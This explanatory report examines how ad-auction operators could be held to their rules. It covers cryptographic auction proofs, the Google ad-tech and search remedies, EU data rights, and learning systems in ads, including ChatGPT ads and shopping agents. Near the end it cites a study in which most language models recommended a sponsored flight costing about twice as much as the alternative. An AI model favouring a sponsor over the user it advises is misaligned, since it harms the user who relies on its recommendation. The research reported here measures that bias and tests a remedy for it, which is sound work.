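*ERA* (Niu, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) also hides the amounts of the bids from the exchange, by encrypting them in a way that preserves their order. In simulations, the auction could handle 5.7 million advertisers in 10 ms. But with only 100,000 advertisers, checking the order of the bids took 11 minutes, and preparing for the check took about 14 hours. The design also assumes that the agent who supplies the encrypted bids does not collude with the exchange.

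### Hiding losing bids from the operator

Under VEX, the exchange sees all the bids once bidding has closed and could use them to set price floors in later auctions, as the states allege Google did. Two newer designs prevent this by splitting each bid between two parties.

Bhatnagar, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Vickrey Auctions for Online Advertising*, ask each bidder for a number at every possible price: 1 if its bid is at or below that price, and 0 if it is higher. The bidder splits each number into two random-looking shares, such as 37 and −36 for a 1, and gives one to the reader's browser and the other to the exchange. Each party adds up the shares it holds. By combining their totals, they can find the second-highest bid:

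price = the lowest amount that all bidders but one bid at or below

In the example, one bid is at or below $7.99 and two are at or below $8.00, so the price is $8.00. The retailer is the only bidder with a 0 at that price, so it wins. Neither party learns that the retailer bid $10.

With 50 bidders, this took about 158 ms, including 120 ms of network delay. Checking that the bidders are authorised takes about another 270 ms, and the researchers suggest doing it only for a random sample of auctions.

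*Addax* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) describes an auction that splits the bids between the publisher and a helper server and leaves a public record anyone can check. A second-price auction with 96 bidders took 579 ms, almost all of it network delay, compared with 181 seconds using general-purpose encryption. The researchers expect the ad to load while the reader is looking at the page, so missing the usual time limit may be tolerable. The extra computing is harder to dismiss, since this version needs about 16 times as much as an ordinary exchange and a slower version needs about five times as much.

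Both designs fail if certain parties collude. Addax needs either the publisher or the helper server to be honest. The design by Bhatnagar and colleagues tolerates one dishonest party among the browser, the exchange and a third party that prepares random numbers in advance. If Google ran the exchange and the reader used Chrome, Google would control both halves of every bid.

Proofs that an auction followed its rules are becoming quick to make and check. *Censorship-Resistant Sealed-Bid Auctions on Blockchains* (2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Its auction proof takes about 13 ms to make and 1 ms to check. In *Cryptobazaar*, Jovanovic, Kavousi and colleagues (2026) aim to reveal only the winning price, and they list ad exchanges among the digital auctions that motivate their work.

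### Public-broadcast auctions

Akbarpour and Li's trilemma assumes that the operator talks to each bidder privately. Chitra and colleagues drop that assumption. In their auction, everyone sees every message at once, over a channel such as a public blockchain, and the operator cannot delay, change or delete messages. Each bidder broadcasts a commitment and pays a deposit. When the operator closes the bidding, the bidders broadcast their bids, and the operator applies the second-price rule with a floor. A bidder that fails to reveal its bid loses its deposit to the winner.

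The operator can still invent bidders, but it has to choose their bids without knowing the real ones. Suppose it commits to false bids of $7, $9 and $11, while the retailer bids $10 and the hotel chain bids $5. It reveals only the $7 and $9 bids, raising the price from $5 to $9. It gains $4 but loses the deposit on the unrevealed $11 bid, so a deposit of more than $4 makes the trick unprofitable. A single false bid of $9 would also raise the price to $9, without losing a deposit, but the operator would lose the sale whenever the retailer bid less than $9. If the floor is already set to maximise revenue, that risk outweighs the gain on average.

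The auction is therefore truthful, credible and revenue-maximising, and it takes only two rounds. It escapes the trilemma because bidders act twice and communicate in public. The proof assumes that bidders' values are independent and that very high values are not too common. If F(v) is the probability that a value is below v, and f(v) is its density, then

v − (1 − F(v)) ÷ f(v)

must rise by at least α dollars for each extra dollar of v, where α is some number above zero. For values spread evenly between zero and $12, the expression equals 2v − 12, so α is 2 and the condition holds.

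If messages pass through the operator instead, α must be at least 1 to guarantee credibility. The operator could ask the hotel chain to reveal its $5 bid first, hide the hotel chain from the retailer, and show the retailer a false commitment to $6. The retailer would then pay $6 instead of $5 and see nothing wrong. Chitra and colleagues show that basing false bids on real ones in this way can be profitable when α is below 1.

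*Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) extends the approach to some markets that sell combinations of services, but requires a new commitment whenever the participants change, which on an ad exchange can happen with every impression. Rival advertisers also tend to value the same readers, so their values are not independent. Speed is also an obstacle, since Zhong and colleagues waited about seven seconds for a blockchain to confirm a change. Public broadcast looks better suited to large, infrequent sales than to single impressions.

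*Foundations of Platform-Assisted Auctions* (2025) models an auction more like an ad exchange, with a platform between the seller and the buyers. The seller also makes a commitment, and both sides reject the auction if the platform doesn't send them a summary of the commitments in time.

A simpler alternative is to publish all the bids and bidders' names after the auction, as the American telecoms regulator does for its spectrum auctions. Banchio and colleagues point out that this could make a second-price auction credible, unless the auctioneer can invent bidders. On an ad exchange, publishing this information would also show competitors what each advertiser pays for each kind of reader.

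### Does any ad exchange use these methods?

VEX, ERA, Addax and the browser-based design are research prototypes. The exchange CloudX says it uses secure hardware instead. According to its *Trusted Execution for Auctions*, CloudX ranks bids inside an enclave, an isolated part of an Amazon cloud server. The enclave produces an attestation, a signed record that identifies the code it ran. The record also includes the floor, the winner, the runner-up, and commitments to the bids and any adjustments. Buyers can compare the code's fingerprint with the one they expect from the published source code.

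Pellegrino and Downs's *The Trust Problem in Ad Tech (And How We Solved It)* calls this proof "that every single auction is fair." CloudX's documentation supports a narrower claim, that the enclave ran the auction as configured. CloudX collects the bids outside the enclave, chooses the bid adjustments and can reject the winning ad afterwards. If CloudX configured the auction to reduce one buying tool's bids by 10%, the attestation would confirm that the enclave had applied the reduction.

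Secure hardware also has weaknesses. Zhong and colleagues describe how an operator could run the same encrypted bids through an enclave twice. The first run might show that the retailer won at $8. If the operator left out the retailer's bid on the second run, the bank would win at $5, and the operator would know both losing bids. Preventing this takes extra safeguards. Users also have to trust the hardware and inspect the code for back doors.

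Even so, attestations could show when the auction's code changes, which outside tests detect poorly. Each new version has a new fingerprint, so an advertiser that couldn't read the code would still know exactly when to start comparing prices. The operator would also need to commit to its settings, since it could change a floor or an adjustment without changing the code.

The Trade Desk has promised to publish the auction logic for OpenAds, its auction service, and to provide "code attestations." AdExchanger reports that the company previewed an attestation feature at an industry conference. The Current, The Trade Desk's own news site, quotes a Guardian executive who wants publishers to be able to check that the highest bid wins. But attesting to the auction code would not show how The Trade Desk's buying tool had calculated its bids.

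Google has used secure hardware for a different purpose, to keep information about readers from advertisers. Its Protected Audience services ran ad auctions on such hardware, according to *Transparent Attested DNS for Confidential Computing Services* (2025). Users had to trust that at least one of the coordinators holding the decryption keys was honest. AdExchanger's *Google Ads Will Now Use A Trusted Execution Environment By Default* describes another use, matching advertisers' customer data.

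### What would a proof have caught?

The answers in the table concern a proof that AdX chose the right winner and price, given the bids and floor it received. They are inferences from how courts, Google or its opponents describe each practice.

| Practice | Would AdX pass? | What else the proof would have to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Project Bernanke | Yes | The buying tool: clients' original bids, the bids it forwarded and what it charged |
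| Dynamic revenue share | Yes | The fee and the publisher's payout on each sale |
| Reserve Price Optimization | Only if the rules let AdX set its own floors | Who set the floor, and from what data |
| First Look | Yes | The ad server: all competing offers and the order in which it considered them |
| Last Look | Yes | When AdX learned the outside bid and when it fixed its own price |
| Unified Pricing Rules | Yes | The floors that publishers were allowed to set |

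Bernanke shows that a valid proof might be of little use, because bids can be changed before they reach the exchange. In auction A of the earlier example, Google Ads drops the $8 bid before AdX sees it, so AdX correctly sets the price at $7. In auction B, Google Ads raises a bid before sending it to AdX, which correctly lets it win. Both auctions would pass a VEX audit. Bhatnagar and colleagues explicitly leave out how bidders compute their bids and how the exchange bills the winner.

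To catch Bernanke, the proof would have to begin with the advertiser's own instructions. Google Ads would commit to every client's bid, then prove that it had forwarded the two highest unchanged and charged the winner correctly. Because its advertisers pay by the click, the proof would also have to cover the predicted click rate that converts their bids to CPM. If Google could secretly lower that rate, it could lower the bid and the rest of the proof would still hold.

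The publisher could sign its floor and enter it as an extra bid before bidding closes. An AdX floor based on past bids would then fail the audit, unless the published rules allowed it. For Last Look, AdX and the outside exchanges would similarly all have to commit to their bids before any of them saw another's. But this would replace Google's rule. Under that rule, AdX could prove that it had used the outside bid exactly as Google intended.

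First Look is the clearest example of a contested rule that Google could fully prove it had followed. Google could commit to every exchange's offer and prove that DFP considered AdX first, found that its bid met the publisher's floor, and sold it the impression. The publisher would then see how much more another exchange had offered, but it would need some other way to get the rule changed, because the proof would show only that DFP had followed it. Judge Brinkema thought the rule might have been permissible without Google's monopoly power. The proof would not show whether Google had that power, since a small exchange with the same rule could produce an identical proof.

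## What oversight have courts and regulators ordered, and what could it catch?

Judge Brinkema has ordered an end to First Look, Last Look and the Unified Pricing Rules, and has put Google's display auctions under outside supervision. Judge Mehta has ordered narrower supervision for search ads, and European law gives advertisers and publishers a right to price and fee data. None of these measures existed when Google launched Project Bernanke and dynamic revenue share (DRS), but the two programmes are a good test of what the new powers could find.

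### The Virginia remedies

In a two-page order on 2 September 2026, Brinkema refused the three structural changes the government wanted: the sale of AdX, the publication of DFP's final auction logic (the code that makes the last choice among competing bids), and a later sale of the rest of DFP if competition had not returned. Her 106-page opinion became public two weeks later. *Google Ad Tech Monopoly Remedies Requires Behavioral Changes With Oversight* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes her view that a forced sale was "neither realistic nor needed." According to PPC Land (2026), she saw no obvious buyer, expected appeals to delay a sale for years, and worried about small publishers who use DFP for free.

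Instead, AdX must send live bids to other companies' ad servers and to Prebid, the open-source software behind most header bidding. DFP must also connect to Prebid. If the connections work, a publisher that leaves DFP will no longer lose the advertisers who use Google Ads. According to Montoya, Google Ads may not favour Google's own products when it bids, unless an advertiser's return-on-investment instructions require it. Rijo reports that Google had already withdrawn the Unified Pricing Rules in December 2025, nine months before the order.

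Two of the duties require Google to give publishers data on winning and losing bids and to publish technical documentation of how DFP selects a winner, according to Rijo (2026), in *PubMatic CEO says Google needs up to 15 months to open AdX*. The Department of Justice lists disclosure of how the auctions work among the concessions Google made during the remedies phase.

| | Government's request | Google's offer | Brinkema's decision |
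|---|---|---|---|
| AdX | Sale within 12 months | Keep it, and send live bids to rival ad servers | No sale; live bids to rival ad servers and Prebid |
| DFP's final auction logic | Publish the code within 12 months | Share data that would let publishers see how it works | No publication of code; documentation and bid data |
| Rest of DFP | Sale after three years if competition had not returned | Keep it | No sale |
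| Length of the conduct rules | Ten years or more | Six years, up from an earlier offer of three | Six years, which the court can extend |
| Supervision | Independent trustee with full access to source code | Trustee with access to data, technology and employees | Monitor and technical committee |

Accounts of the government's request differ. PPC Land puts it at ten years, Schwartz at more than 12, and Montoya at 15.

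Brinkema left the two sides to draft the final judgment together. On 2 October they filed a 41-page draft that shows both versions in square brackets wherever they disagreed. The government wants AdX open to rivals within six months and Google wants 12 (Rijo, 2026, *DOJ seeks 6 months, Google 12, to open its ad exchange*). Under Google's wording, publishers outside the United States could wait up to 24 months. Brinkema had not signed the judgment by 6 October. It will take effect 60 days after the court enters it, and she expects Google to complete the changes within 15 months.

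An appeal could delay them further. Google has said since April 2025 that it intends to challenge the finding that it broke the law. Gannett, the Daily Mail and a certified class of other publishers have already had to argue that Google's appeal should not pause a scheduled ad-tech trial in New York, according to Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'*.

### What may the monitor inspect?

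In early October the two sides still disagreed about the monitor's authority, so Brinkema had yet to settle which code, logs, experiments and launch records the monitor could inspect. The government had earlier wanted full access to source code. Google, in a brief opposing a breakup, had offered its trustee the "data, technology, and employee access needed to show trust." Google could use that wording to argue that a particular log or experiment wasn't needed.

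Even with full access, a monitor would have to choose which changes to examine. Suppose Google makes 1,000 changes to its display products in a year and the monitor has time to examine 50. If it picks them at random, it has a 5% chance of examining any particular one. It could narrow the search by ranking launches by Google's own revenue forecasts. Google's staff projected $230 million from Bernanke in 2013, so that programme would probably have ranked near the top. The monitor would also need running totals, because Google could split a large change into several small ones.

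The draft judgment applies to Google Ads and to Google Ad Manager, which now combines DFP and AdX, but not to DV360. A monitor could therefore ask about a programme like Bernanke, which ran in Google Ads, but the draft would give it no basis for asking about Project Poirot, which ran in DV360. The draft also excludes ads in mobile apps, in-stream video and streaming services. AdExchanger noted that, under a similar limit in Google's own proposal, First Look and Last Look could continue for other kinds of ads.

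A monitor also relies on people outside Google to report problems, and they may hesitate for fear of retaliation. Brinkema rejected almost all the terms that would have protected them, according to Montoya. Teads, an ad-tech company that sued Google in August 2026, warned investors that suing its largest trading partner risked retaliation. A publisher that earns much of its income through AdX has the same reason not to report problems.

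Publishers can test for themselves whether Google is meeting some of its new duties. Google has to make the new connections functionally equivalent to its own. Rajeev Goel, the chief executive of PubMatic, warns that a connection is of little use if bids arrive too late to compete or if publishers can't use the data that comes with them. PubMatic is suing Google, but the warning is sensible. A publisher could randomly assign impressions to DFP or Prebid and compare how often and how quickly AdX bids through each.

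If AdX bids on 60% of requests through DFP and 57% through Prebid, the publisher needs about 4,200 requests through each route to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. A large site can collect that many in minutes. The test is much faster than watching for a price rise because both routes run at the same time.

### Would bid data have exposed the hidden programmes?

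With bid data, publishers could have detected DRS within days by comparing winning bids with their payouts. In the earlier example, this comparison could reveal the fees of 15% and 25%.

But this works only if Google reports each bid before deducting its fee. If Google reported the $9.50 bid as $8.08, the amount left after its fee, the data would match the payout. The two drafts differ on data rights, among other points, so the final wording could decide whether publishers would notice another variable fee.

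The same data would not have revealed Bernanke, because it would include only the bids that Google Ads sent to AdX after Google Ads had dropped some and raised others. DFP's documentation would not have helped either, because DFP played no part in the scheme.

The ban on discriminatory bidding covers Google Ads, but it targets bids that favour Google's exchange. If Google Ads dropped second bids on every exchange, it could argue that it treated them equally. The monitor could detect this only by comparing the bids Google Ads calculated for its clients with the bids it sent.

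The remedies Brinkema refused would not have exposed Bernanke either. Under the government's plan, Google would have sold AdX and published part of DFP's code but kept Google Ads, where the programme ran. A new owner of AdX could also have varied its fee from one impression to the next, as Chris Kane expected other exchanges to do. The benefit of the sale would have been to remove Google's reason to favour AdX.

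### Material changes to the search auction

In the search case, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ordered Google in September 2025 to publicly disclose material changes to its ad auctions. Digiday reports that a five-member technical committee, with expertise in artificial intelligence, economics and privacy, reviews the disclosures. Its other duties include vetting the competitors who will receive Google's search data and deciding how to protect that data. The remedies last six years.

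A committee that reviews only what Google discloses can check whether a disclosure is clear, but to find a change that Google left out, it needs launch records or the right to question staff. The government asked for such powers, and Google (2025) objected to what it called unlimited compliance reports, written questions, interviews and document requests. Judge Mehta of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia settled the terms of the judgment that December.

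The plaintiffs also have to report on Google's compliance, with input from the committee. They filed the first report, the Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026), in May 2026.

How much Google would disclose depends on which changes count as material. Google's staff had thought a 10% price increase was safe because ordinary fluctuations would hide it. If Google used the same reasoning to decide what was material, it would disclose the least about the changes that are hardest for advertisers to notice. A threshold based on the results of Google's experiments would catch smaller increases if it applied to their combined effect. Three launches that each raise prices by 4% together raise them by 12.5%, but none would reach a 5% threshold on its own.

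The content of a disclosure also matters. Suppose Google announces a change that raises prices by 5%, but doesn't disclose the increase. An advertiser already has its earlier prices, so with the noise assumed earlier, it could measure the increase about eight months after the announcement. A hundred advertisers who pooled their data would need about nine weeks, if a quarter of the noise were common to them all. If Google published its own experimental result with the announcement, they would learn the size of the increase that day.

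The disclosure duty may not survive the appeals. Google and the government asked the appeals court in Washington to hear the case as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The government mainly objects that the remedies let Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple and others, as MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026) reports. Google is contesting the whole case, arguing that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws," according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). If the judges agree that Google only competed, the disclosure duty will end with the rest of the judgment.

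### Price and fee data under the Digital Markets Act

The European Union has gone further in giving customers data of their own. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, even if no one has proved an abuse. Google has had to comply since March 2024.

Under Article 5(9) of the EU's Digital Markets Act, an advertiser can ask Google for free daily data on each of its ads. Google has to report the price and fees the advertiser paid, what the publisher received, and the metrics used to calculate those amounts. Article 5(10) gives publishers the matching right to see what they received and what the advertiser paid. Google needs each side's consent to share its figures with the other. If one side refuses, the other gets only a daily average.

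This is close to matching payments with receipts, which would have exposed DRS, and it avoids having to join two sets of records. How much it would reveal depends on how finely Google breaks down the figures. A report on each impression would show the varying fees within a day of the first request, but a daily total would average them out. Article 6(8) also gives advertisers and publishers access to data for their own checks, including unaggregated data, but its wording refers to verifying ad space rather than fees.

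Bernanke would also have been detectable in this data. In the earlier example, Google Ads' margin was 12.5% in auction A and minus 16.7% in auction B. With about 100,000 impressions of each kind, that difference would stand out from the random variation caused by per-click billing.

In practice, a single ad would win some auctions like A and others like B, so its average margin might look normal. The scheme would be easiest to see if someone compared advertisers who usually bid high with those who usually bid low. That requires many advertisers to share their data, or a regulator who can collect it.

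The Act gives advertisers little help in detecting a small rise in search prices. They already know what they pay for a click, and Google is the publisher on its own results page, so there are no outside publisher's receipts to compare with their payments. The duty to report the metrics behind a price could help if it covered the quality charge and the runner-up's score. Article 21 gives the Commission a broader power to demand data, algorithms and information about tests. If the Commission asked for the results of Google's pricing experiments, it could learn the size of a price increase without waiting for advertisers to notice it.

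### The European Commission's undecided remedy

The Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in September 2025 in a separate case under the EU's older competition rules. It ordered Google to stop favouring its own ad-tech services and to resolve the conflict of interest that comes from serving both sides of the market, but left Google to propose how.

In November 2025 Google offered product changes instead of a sale, including separate price floors for individual buyers and better connections to rivals' products. PPC Land notes that these changes closely resemble what Brinkema later ordered. The Commission has tested the proposals with other companies in the market. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, has indicated that a structural remedy appears necessary, and the competition lawyer Damien Geradin called the proposals "entirely useless." In January 2026 Google asked the EU's General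 Court to annul the Commission's decision.

The European remedy was still undecided when Brinkema ruled. Thomas Höppner, a lawyer who has litigated against Google in Europe, expected her decision to have "some chilling effect" in Brussels. The decision doesn't bind the European Commission, which had reached the opposite conclusion about conduct rules. According to Rijo, the Commission reasoned that Google had repeatedly changed its practices to avoid detection while preserving their effects.

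### Can anyone police conduct rules?

The government made much the same argument in Virginia. Its lawyer Matthew Huppert predicted that under conduct rules Google would "test boundaries every step of the way" and the court would face endless litigation, The Current reported. The Department of Justice argued in its final brief that only structural relief would stop Google from "exploiting new roads to monopoly" (quoted in The Current, 2025). One slide it showed the court was headed "Opaque Digital Markets Are Difficult to Monitor."

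The department listed ways Google could regain its advantage, including responding more slowly to rivals, providing poorer information about readers, limiting the number of bids, charging different customers different prices, and changing its algorithms. Some of these are harder to police than others. A publisher with two connections to AdX can measure delays and missing bids. But a change to how Google Ads calculates its bids could have the same effect on rivals, and only someone with access to the code or the experiments could confirm the cause.

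Google's record in another case supports the government's concern. In July 2026, a Stockholm court awarded damages to the payments company Klarna after finding that Google's 2017 changes to its shopping service had never ended the abuse the Commission had condemned. That ruling took almost nine years even though anyone could look at the shopping results, and changes inside an auction are much harder to see.

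Karen Dunn argued for Google that the conduct rules could be in place within 12 to 18 months, while an appeal could delay a sale for years. She also said that a publicly traded company's accountability was a sufficient guarantee. That argument is weak, because Google was publicly traded the whole time it ran Bernanke without telling publishers. Google made a better case in its brief, where it offered longer monitoring and specific rules against circumvention, and argued that antitrust law doesn't allow a court to break up a company merely because it doubts that the company will obey an order.

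Brinkema agreed with Google. She attributed the government's position to a lack of trust and, as Schwartz quotes her, "an unrealistic desire for certainty." She is right that a sale would not have brought certainty, because a separate AdX could still have hidden its fees. But the rules she chose work only if somebody can detect a breach while they are in force. Outsiders took eight years to learn how Bernanke worked, longer than the rules' six-year term. If Google launched a similar programme now and the monitor missed it, the supervision could end before publishers found out.

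### How soon would each power have worked?

The answers below are inferences from how Google or its opponents describe the programmes. They assume that the power existed when Google made the change.

| Power | Dynamic revenue share | Project Bernanke | A 5% rise in search prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bid data for publishers | Within days, if Google reports bids before its fee | Never, because the dropped bid is missing from the data | Outside the display case |
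| Documentation of how DFP picks a winner | On publication, if it covers AdX's fee | Never, because the programme ran in Google Ads | Outside the display case |
| Monitor with code, logs, experiments and launch records | At the first review of AdX's fees | At the first review that compares clients' bids with those Google Ads sent | Outside the display case |
| Public disclosure of material search changes | Outside the search case | Outside the search case | On the day, if Google gives the price effect; after about eight months if it gives only the date; possibly never if 5% is not material |
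| Digital Markets Act price and fee data | Within a day of a request, if the figures cover single impressions | After weeks or months, if many advertisers combine their figures | Shows the higher price at once, but not the cause |
| The Commission's power to demand algorithms and test results | When it asks about fees | When it asks about Google Ads' bids | When it asks for pricing experiments |
| Sale of AdX | No effect on what publishers can see | No effect, because Google keeps Google Ads | No effect |

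## What changes when the market is run by learning systems?

Courts and monitors can most easily oversee changes that the operator's staff choose, describe in writing and launch on a known date. In more and more ad markets, a learning system makes the choices. Engineers train it on past results instead of writing its rules by hand. Reserve Price Optimization, which allegedly set each buyer's price floor from its past bids, was an early and simple example. By late 2026, learning systems also chose advertisers' bids, matched ads to chatbot conversations and, in some cases, shopped on people's behalf.

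### Campaigns in which the operator sets the bids

Google's Performance Max buys ad space across all of Google's services through a single campaign. The advertiser supplies a budget, a goal such as a sale, text and images, and hints about likely customers (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Performance Max*). Google's software then bids for the advertiser in auctions that Google also runs. Google planned to start moving older features of search campaigns in September 2026 to AI Max, a more automated product (Adegbola, 2026, *Google sets AI Max migration timeline for Search campaigns*).

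An advertiser can give Google a target, such as an average of $10 per sale, instead of a bid. Until August 2026, most campaigns limited by their budget could pay less per sale than their target. Google then changed its software to hold them closer to the target. Rijo (2026), in *Google optimises its own revenue. Advertisers have to optimise theirs*, repeats Google's example of a campaign that has a $10 target but has been paying $5 per sale. The new software moves that average towards $10. If the campaign had a budget of $1,000 a day and reached the target, its daily sales would fall from 200 to 100, and Google would still receive $1,000. Ginny Marvin, Google's liaison to advertisers, confirmed that the change would not help a campaign with a $100 target that was paying $125 per sale.

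Google announced the change two months in advance. It later published the rollout dates, 17 to 27 August (Schwartz, 2026, *Google's August 17 Target-Based Bidding Update Finished August 27*). An advertiser who preferred to pay $5 could also enter $5 as its target. Publishers had no such notice or choice under Project Bernanke.

Even with the dates, the effect is hard to measure from outside. The advertising vendor smec found that budget-limited campaigns had been earning 20% more per dollar than their targets required and lost that surplus within three weeks (Rijo, 2026, *Budget-limited campaigns lost their 20% ROAS surplus in 3 weeks, smec finds*). At one British homeware retailer, the price of a click rose from about 17p to 27p in a week. But campaigns without a budget limit make a poor control group because they bid in the same auctions. According to smec, some of these rival campaigns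 had raised their return targets, which lowers their bids.

### Ads inside chat assistants

OpenAI began selling ads in ChatGPT, its chat assistant, early in 2026. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that by 31 August the business had tens of thousands of advertisers and was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. OpenAI owns the ad space and runs the auction. A custom language model, the kind of software that reads and writes text, coordinates the process, according to Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) gives the main steps, which are OpenAI's own account:

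1. The system turns the conversation into search queries and looks for ads that might match.
2. A language model interprets the conversation and nominates candidates.
3. Filters check each candidate's relevance and likely appeal, and apply rules on targeting, budgets and content.
4. An auction tool, separate from the language model, sets the placement and the price.
5. Another model writes a neutral introduction, and the ad appears below ChatGPT's answer.

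OpenAI's help page describes the pricing rule as a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction." The page, OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, gives no formula. Auctions of this kind usually work like Google's search auction, but with a score that is simply the bid multiplied by a predicted relevance. The winner therefore pays

price = runner-up's bid × runner-up's relevance ÷ winner's relevance

Suppose a hotel chain bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.8, and its only rival bids $4 with a relevance of 0.6. The scores are 4.0 and 2.4, so the hotel chain wins and pays $3.00 a click. OpenAI gives advertisers their clicks, total spending and average prices, but its list of reported figures does not include either relevance score.

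Advertisers are also losing control of their bids. *ChatGPT Ads makes automated bidding the default in new ad groups* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI made automated bidding the default for many new campaigns in August 2026, without guaranteeing any cost, and that only a manual maximum bid set a firm ceiling. In November, OpenAI began replacing that ceiling with a target that its system may bid above or below. *OpenAI Updates ChatGPT Ads Bidding Options* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that maximum bids for click and conversion campaigns will end on 1 January 2027.

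Other assistants give advertisers even less control. Google shows ads in AI Overviews, its AI-written search summaries, and Microsoft shows them in its Copilot assistant. Neither lets advertisers bid for that space separately, according to *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026). Both companies draw the ads from existing campaigns such as Performance Max, and their models divide the spending. Anthropic has promised to keep its assistant, Claude, free of ads.

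### Agents that shop or negotiate

An AI agent is software that carries out a task for someone, such as finding and buying a product. Users of the search assistant Perplexity can already compare and buy products without leaving it. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents in September 2026. In the test, a user who clicks an ad in ChatGPT can start a conversation with an agent that the business pays for. Some ads are now meant for agents themselves, and *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures servers that supply them.

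A shopping agent may have no ranking formula to publish, because it uses a language model to read the offers and choose between them. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) studied such choices in a simulated market, where assistants bought services from businesses on behalf of users. When one experiment listed three identical businesses in different orders, their position in the search results had a fairly modest effect on the assistants' choices.

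The order in which offers arrived mattered much more. Depending on the model and the conditions, agents accepted the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never the third. If order had made no difference, they would have accepted each of the three about a third of the time. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always took the first offer without waiting for another. Both models are now old, and newer agents may wait for more offers.

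An operator that controls the messages between agents could exploit this impatience without changing a price. It would only have to deliver its own offer first or delay its rivals' offers by a second. The buyer's record would show one acceptable offer and nothing to compare it with. First Look gave AdX a similar advantage.

### Higher prices without a rule

Google's employees designed Bernanke, named it and forecast its revenue. A learning system could reach a similar result through routine retraining.

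Suppose engineers train 20 versions of a pricing model every month, and the versions' prices differ by chance, with a standard deviation of 1%. The engineers test all 20 and launch the one that earns the most. If buyers don't cut back when prices rise, that is the version with the highest prices. On average, the highest of 20 is about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so prices rise by about 1.9%. If each month's versions start from the last winner, prices rise by about 25% in a year. Nobody has decided to raise them, and the launch records show only that each new version did better in testing.

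The increase could also come from the relevance score. If a new version rates the hotel chain at 0.6 instead of 0.8, the chain's score falls to 3.0. It still wins, but its price rises from $3.00 to $4.00. The operator has followed the second-price rule exactly, so a cryptographic proof that covered only the auction would pass.

These examples show what could happen, not what OpenAI or Google has done. The closest evidence is from the search case, where Google's staff looked for launches to meet revenue targets, but people, rather than a learning system, had designed and named those launches.

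Nightly retraining would also make disclosure rules harder to apply. The operator would either have to announce a change every day or never announce one because no single change is large enough to require it. A disclosure threshold based on the combined effect of changes, as suggested for search ads, would matter even more here.

### When the operator also supplies the buyer's agent

In the display market, an advertiser could in principle compare what it paid with what a publisher received. ChatGPT's advertisers have no independent publisher to check with, because OpenAI sells its own ad space.

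Outside software only partly fills that gap. OpenAI has signed deals with the ad-tech firms Magnite and PubMatic, whose clients can set budgets and bid for ChatGPT ads, according to The Information's *OpenAI Sign Deals With Magnite, PubMatic to Fill Unused ChatGPT Ad Space*. These firms could pool their clients' records of bids and prices, but OpenAI's system still controls which ads appear.

Replacing a maximum bid with a target average removes another check. With a maximum of $4, no click can cost more than $4, so Google could at least tell its search advertisers that they never paid more than their maximum bid. With a target of $4, OpenAI's system can buy three clicks at $2, $4 and $6 and meet the target exactly. If the correct price of the third click was $5, the advertiser has overpaid by $1, but its report still shows the $4 average it asked for.

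Users have a similar problem when the assistant that advises them also earns money from sellers. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues of 23 language models in such conflicts. Most of the models recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative.

*Just Ask for a Table* repeats the experiments with 12 models and adds a remedy. A user request of about 30 tokens (roughly 20 words) removed the preference for the sponsored product in every model tested, though the remedy does not apply to harmful sponsored products. The result is encouraging for users who think to ask, but a shopping agent working alone will make the request only if its user or designer has told it to.

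These experiments show how models may behave when they have information about a sponsor. OpenAI says it avoids the problem by running ads on separate models and code, and that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers. An advertiser could test this by switching its campaign on and off in randomly chosen hours while test accounts ask ChatGPT for recommendations. Suppose the hotel chain normally appears in 20% of answers. About 1,100 independent conversations with the campaign on and 1,100 with it off would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Software could run those conversations far more cheaply than human testers.

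### Prices and rankings that differ by person

Bidders in one display auction can compare records of the same impression. In ChatGPT, the choice of ad depends on the conversation and, if the user allows it, other account information, so two advertisers may have no comparable sales. Osmundson (2026), in *6 Months Into ChatGPT Ads, Advertisers Still Don’t Know What 'Good' Looks Like*, reports that prices ranged from $3 to $22 a click and that OpenAI had published no benchmarks to explain the gap. An advertiser paying $22 may be reaching more valuable customers, facing stronger rivals or getting worse treatment.

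Auditors can remove some of these differences by inventing the customers. *The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026) used six automated TikTok accounts that differed in age group and interests. Over 10 days they encountered 7,095 videos, which the researchers' software sorted into ads and ordinary content. To measure personalisation, the study calculated

profiling effect = share of ads matching the account's interest − share on that topic shown to accounts of the same age with other interests

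If 40% of the ads shown to a fitness account are about fitness, compared with 10% for the other accounts, the effect is 30 percentage points. Without the 10% figure, an auditor might mistake a month with many fitness ads for personal targeting.

The adult fitness account received 301 formal ads (those placed through TikTok's own ad system), while the minor's account received none. For gaming, the figures were 207 and seven. Minors saw fewer ads overall, but the study found that the ads they did see were poorly disclosed and closely matched to their interests, which an audit that counted only formal ads would have missed.

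With so few accounts, the study can reveal a large difference in treatment but gives only a rough estimate of its size across TikTok. It also measures which ads people see, not what advertisers pay. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees ads in ChatGPT and likewise doesn't measure what advertisers pay.

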